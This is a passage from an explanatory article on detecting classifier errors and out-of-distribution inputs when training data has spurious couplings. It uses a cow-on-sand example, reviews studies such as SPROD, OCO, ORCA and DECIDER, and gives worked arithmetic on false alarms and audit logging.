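The cow logit is half the sum of these numbers, and the camel logit is the same with the opposite sign. If the numbers vary independently and follow bell curves, the scores are:

| | Shape | Ground | Confidence | Energy score | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cow on grass | 1 | 4 | 99% (cow) | 2.51 | 0 |
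| Typical cow on sand | 1 | −4 | 95% (camel) | 1.55 | 4 |
| Threshold that 95% of ordinary photographs pass | | | 88% | 1.14 | 6 |

The classifier labels the cow a camel, and no score triggers an alarm because the ground is typical for a camel and the cow's shape is only two standard deviations from a camel's.

A distance score would do better if the network measured shape more precisely. If the standard deviation for shape were 0.5, D² would be 16, well above the threshold. The other two scores would still miss the cow because they depend only on the sum of shape and ground, and normal variation in the ground hides the mismatch.

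### Stronger couplings make detection harder

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested how couplings in the training data affect these scores. They trained classifiers on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds had their usual background. They then tested the energy score on landscapes without birds and on pictures unrelated to the training data. This table shows how many of these pictures the detector missed when its threshold let through 95% of ordinary ones, a measure called FPR95:

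| Test pictures | 50% usual background | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes without birds | 60% | 74% | 74% |
| Unrelated scenes (iSUN) | 20% | 43% | 57% |
| Numbers (SVHN) | 15% | 26% | 44% |

A detector that guessed at random would miss 95%. The results for landscapes varied by about 12 points between runs, so the rise from 60% to 74% is uncertain. The increases for the other pictures are larger, and Ming and colleagues saw similar trends on other datasets.

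The landscapes pass because they contain the background that usually accompanies one of the birds. The classifier labelled 94% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 81% of the land scenes "landbird". In the cow example, the model would classify an empty meadow with a shape number of 0 as a cow with 98% confidence. Ming and colleagues also proved that if a classifier relies on the background, inputs with no trace of any class can produce any level of confidence.

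Distance scores helped much more with unrelated pictures than with empty landscapes. With 70% of birds on their usual background, the Mahalanobis distance missed 0.8% of the unrelated pictures, while softmax confidence missed 48%. For the empty landscapes, the figures were 69% and 75%.

Unlike an empty landscape, which has the companion concept but no bird, a cow on sand combines two concepts that the model knows. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied such combinations by letting models decline to answer when their confidence was low. On five datasets in which certain concepts were known to occur together, this raised average accuracy but helped much less on rare combinations. In MNLI, declining half of all inputs raised accuracy on the worst group from 65% to 75%, while the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

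In CelebA, a dataset of face photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, accuracy on the worst group fell as the model declined to classify more inputs. This can happen when a model is more confident in its errors than in its correct answers. Suppose a model correctly classifies 40 of 100 photographs of cows on sand, and declines to classify the 50 it is least confident about. If those 50 include 35 of the 40 it got right, its accuracy on the other 50 is 10%, down from 40% on all 100.

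The problem can be serious in medicine. Many patients with fluid around a lung have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. Patients with fluid but no tube may still be undiagnosed. Jones and colleagues found that letting models decline uncertain inputs helped every group after they trained the models to be about equally accurate on all groups. That training requires group labels, which a co-occurrence audit could supply.

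### Better detectors and a more basic objection

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, confirmed that couplings weaken detectors, especially those based on the model's output, and partly overcame the problem. Their method, SPROD, works as follows:

1. Average the features of each class to get one *prototype* per class.
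2. Classify the training examples by their nearest prototype. Those that land in the wrong class get a prototype of their own.
3. Within each class, move every example to its nearest prototype and recalculate the averages.
4. Score new inputs by their distance to the nearest prototype.

The average AUROC on five datasets with strong couplings was 85.0 for SPROD, 80.3 for distance to the nearest training examples, and 61.9 for softmax confidence (50 is chance). On UrbanCars, softmax confidence scored 38.5, so it rated unfamiliar pictures as more normal than ordinary ones. SPROD still missed an average of 49% of unfamiliar pictures at the usual threshold, and on CelebA its AUROC was only 61.6.

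Part of the improvement over the 2021 results may come from using a different network. Ming and colleagues trained theirs on Waterbirds. Zohrabi and colleagues mainly used a general-purpose network without further training, and found that training it on Waterbirds generally made detection worse. A developer may therefore get better detection from a separate network than from the deployed model's own features.

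SPROD is not designed to flag rare combinations. If the training data contains a few cows on sand, they are likely to get their own prototype, so the detector will treat another cow on sand as normal. This could help it classify the animal correctly. But if the training data contains no cows on sand, SPROD has no examples from which to build that prototype.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores can't solve the underlying problem, which is that the scores don't measure whether an input came from somewhere other than the training data. Softmax confidence measures how uncertain the predicted label is, and distance measures how unusual the features are. When they trained a network on planes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis distance barely distinguished dogs from the training classes (an AUROC of 0.54), because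 separating those classes hadn't required the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

This problem shrank only slowly as models got larger. Even for the largest image model tested, a classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures could not completely separate the two.

Their other criticism is that models are often unsure about ordinary pictures that contain several objects, which causes false alarms in OOD detection. This matters less for predicting errors. If the model is likely to mislabel such pictures, a warning is useful whether or not they are out of distribution. Confident errors are the greater concern, and neither kind of score reliably finds them.

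### Results for language models

Li, Lu and colleagues also tested BART, an older language model, trained on MNLI. Scores based on uncertainty missed over 95% of examples from SNLI and over 92% from another dataset, about as bad as guessing. But SNLI uses the same three labels as MNLI, so BART may have answered many of those examples correctly.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on couplings. The researchers created 20,000 fictional people and varied how often a surname determined facts such as a person's birthplace. As this coupling grew stronger, detectors for false answers became less accurate, including those that use the model's internal activity. Training models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well. Larger models, up to a billion parameters, did no better.

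The researchers then looked for the same pattern in existing models, using a public set of factual questions. To estimate how strongly a question's subject was coupled with the answer, they divided the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention at least one. If 300 articles mention the subject, 200 mention the answer and 100 mention both, the result is 100/400, or 0.25. GPT-5 and the other models they tested gave more confident and more consistent answers when this number was high, though this may partly be because those questions were easier. But detectors for false answers also did worse on those questions. For GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3 model, most detectors were barely better than chance in the most strongly coupled group.

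These are filling-in errors. An alarm for *rare* combinations would miss them, because the false answer and the subject form a common pair.

Access to a model's internal activity may improve error detection only a little beyond what its output allows. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the signals available from a model's output and then added its internal activity. The addition raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

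### Looking up the combination

A developer with a table of training co-occurrences can check an input without relying on the model's confidence. The coverage measures compare whole datasets, but the same table also works for one input:

1. Label the input with the program that labelled the training data.
2. For each pair of concepts, look up how often it occurred in training and how often chance would predict.
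3. Raise an alarm if chance predicts many examples but training had almost none.

This would flag the cow on sand even though the classifier is 95% confident it is a camel, provided the program recognises both the cow and the sand.

*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) introduces a version of this called OCO, which divides the features of a picture into six parts and assigns each part to one of the model's classes. This gives a pattern such as "four dog, two cat", which OCO looks up in a table of patterns from the training pictures. About 55% of ordinary test pictures had a mixed pattern that also occurred in training. Among pictures of subjects very different from those in training, 68% had a mixed pattern that did not occur in training.

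OCO uses the lookup to choose one of three formulas for the final score, rather than flagging every new pattern. In one test, the lookup raised the method's AUROC only from 92.8 to 93.7. The patterns are also hard to interpret. In a photograph of a kelpie, a breed of dog, OCO assigned parts of the picture to "slug" and "stick insect". Its table therefore records which classes the parts resemble, which may not be what the picture shows.

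Looking up pairs of concepts can also miss familiar parts in the wrong arrangement. For example, a cup and a basket may both have a handle and a body, but arranged differently. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses one score for whether each part looks normal and another for whether the parts fit together as they do in training examples.

For most commercial models, outsiders have no table of how often concepts appear together in the training data. *OODBench* (2026) argues that this makes it unclear what counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model that handles both pictures and text. If outsiders use counts from a public dataset instead, they may flag some pairs that are common in the private training data.

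### False alarms

Many new combinations are harmless. CLIP, for example, did about equally well on new and known combinations when searching for photographs. Suppose a service receives 100,000 inputs a day, 1% of them contain a new combination, and the model gets 20% of those and 5% of the rest wrong. With perfect labels, the lookup would raise 1,000 alarms a day, 800 of them for inputs the model handles correctly. It would find 200 of the day's 5,150 errors, about 4%.

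Labelling mistakes make this much worse. An input with ten concepts has 45 pairs. If each familiar pair has a 0.1% chance of wrongly looking new, and the mistakes are independent, about 4.4% of familiar inputs will raise an alarm:

| | Inputs per day | Model errors |
|---|---|---|
| New combination | 1,000 | 200 |
| Familiar, but wrongly flagged as new | 4,360 | 218 |
| Familiar, no alarm | 94,640 | 4,732 |

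Only 8% of the alarms now involve an error, compared with 5% of inputs chosen at random. The usual threshold for OOD scores also produces many false alarms, about 5,000 a day, because it lets through only 95% of ordinary inputs.

Earlier tests can make the alarms more useful. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 inputs contain a group of new combinations that the model gets wrong 80% of the time, and it gets about 13% of the other 900 wrong. An alarm for that group alone would find 80 errors in 100 checks. But a developer can set this alarm only for combinations already tested. It makes sense to send inputs that trigger it to a person immediately and log untested combinations for later review, unless an error would be so harmful that a person should check those immediately too, even if only one alarm in twelve is useful.

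### Detectors that give a readable reason

A low confidence score doesn't show what is wrong with an input. ORCA, the method in Nguyen, Li and Peng's *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025), uses descriptions of each class, such as "humps on back" and "shaggy coat" for a camel. It has CLIP compare a picture with *K* descriptions for every class and keeps the *K* best matches overall. The class with the most matches is the prediction, and its share of the matches is the confidence. If six of the ten best matches describe cars and four describe trucks, the prediction is "car" with 60% confidence.

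A second version gives higher-ranked matches more weight. With three matches, the weights are 0.44, 0.35 and 0.22. Two camel descriptions and one cow description give a confidence of 78% if the cow description ranks last, but 56% if it ranks first.

These are the results on ImageNet for one version of CLIP:

| Method | AUROC for detecting errors | Errors missed when 95% of correct answers pass | Classification accuracy |
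|---|---|---|---|
| Class names, softmax confidence | 79.4 | 72.9% | 58.4% |
| Descriptions, softmax confidence | 80.8 | 71.3% | 63.2% |
| Descriptions, simple ORCA | 80.8 | 69.2% | 63.0% |

The gains are modest, and the descriptions account for all of the improvement in AUROC. ORCA helped more on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, but the second version still missed 71% of errors there, compared with 80% for class names and softmax confidence.

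The list of matches may be more useful than the score. In one picture that included a road, CLIP mistook a ship for a car, and the best matches included "road vehicle", "four wheels" and "trailer". A reviewer could guess from these that the road had caused the error. But ORCA also relies on CLIP, so it can share the coupling that caused the mistake. If all the best matches had described cars, ORCA would have assigned full confidence to the wrong answer.

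In *DECIDER*, Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues compare the deployed classifier with a second version built to rely on the attributes that should matter for each class. A language model lists these attributes, and CLIP helps to build the second version. If the two versions disagree, the detector raises an alarm. It then adjusts the weight of each attribute until the second version gives the same answer as the original, and these adjustments suggest which attributes the original neglected. The method could flag a confident error, such as labelling a cow on sand a camel, but only if the second version recognises the cow.

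### Using the alarms in the next audit

An alarm is more useful to the next audit if the log includes the concepts found, their actual and expected counts in training, the model's answer and a reviewer's verdict. Grouping the alarms by combination then shows how common each combination is and how often the model fails on it, both of which were hard to estimate before launch. If cows on sand raise 300 alarms in a month with three million inputs, they make up at least 0.01% of the traffic, and possibly more because the labeller will miss some of them.

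A few correct answers are not enough evidence to switch off an alarm. If the model gets 30 independent examples of a combination right, its failure rate on that combination could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 independent examples without an error.

Reviewers also need to check a random sample of inputs that raised no alarm, because the log doesn't show which errors the detector missed. Suppose they check 1,000 such photographs and find 50 errors, 12 of them among the 30 photographs taken at dusk. The model is wrong on 40% of the dusk photographs and about 4% of the others. If nobody had labelled the time of day, reviewers can add that label in the next audit and count how often each animal appears at dusk in the training data.
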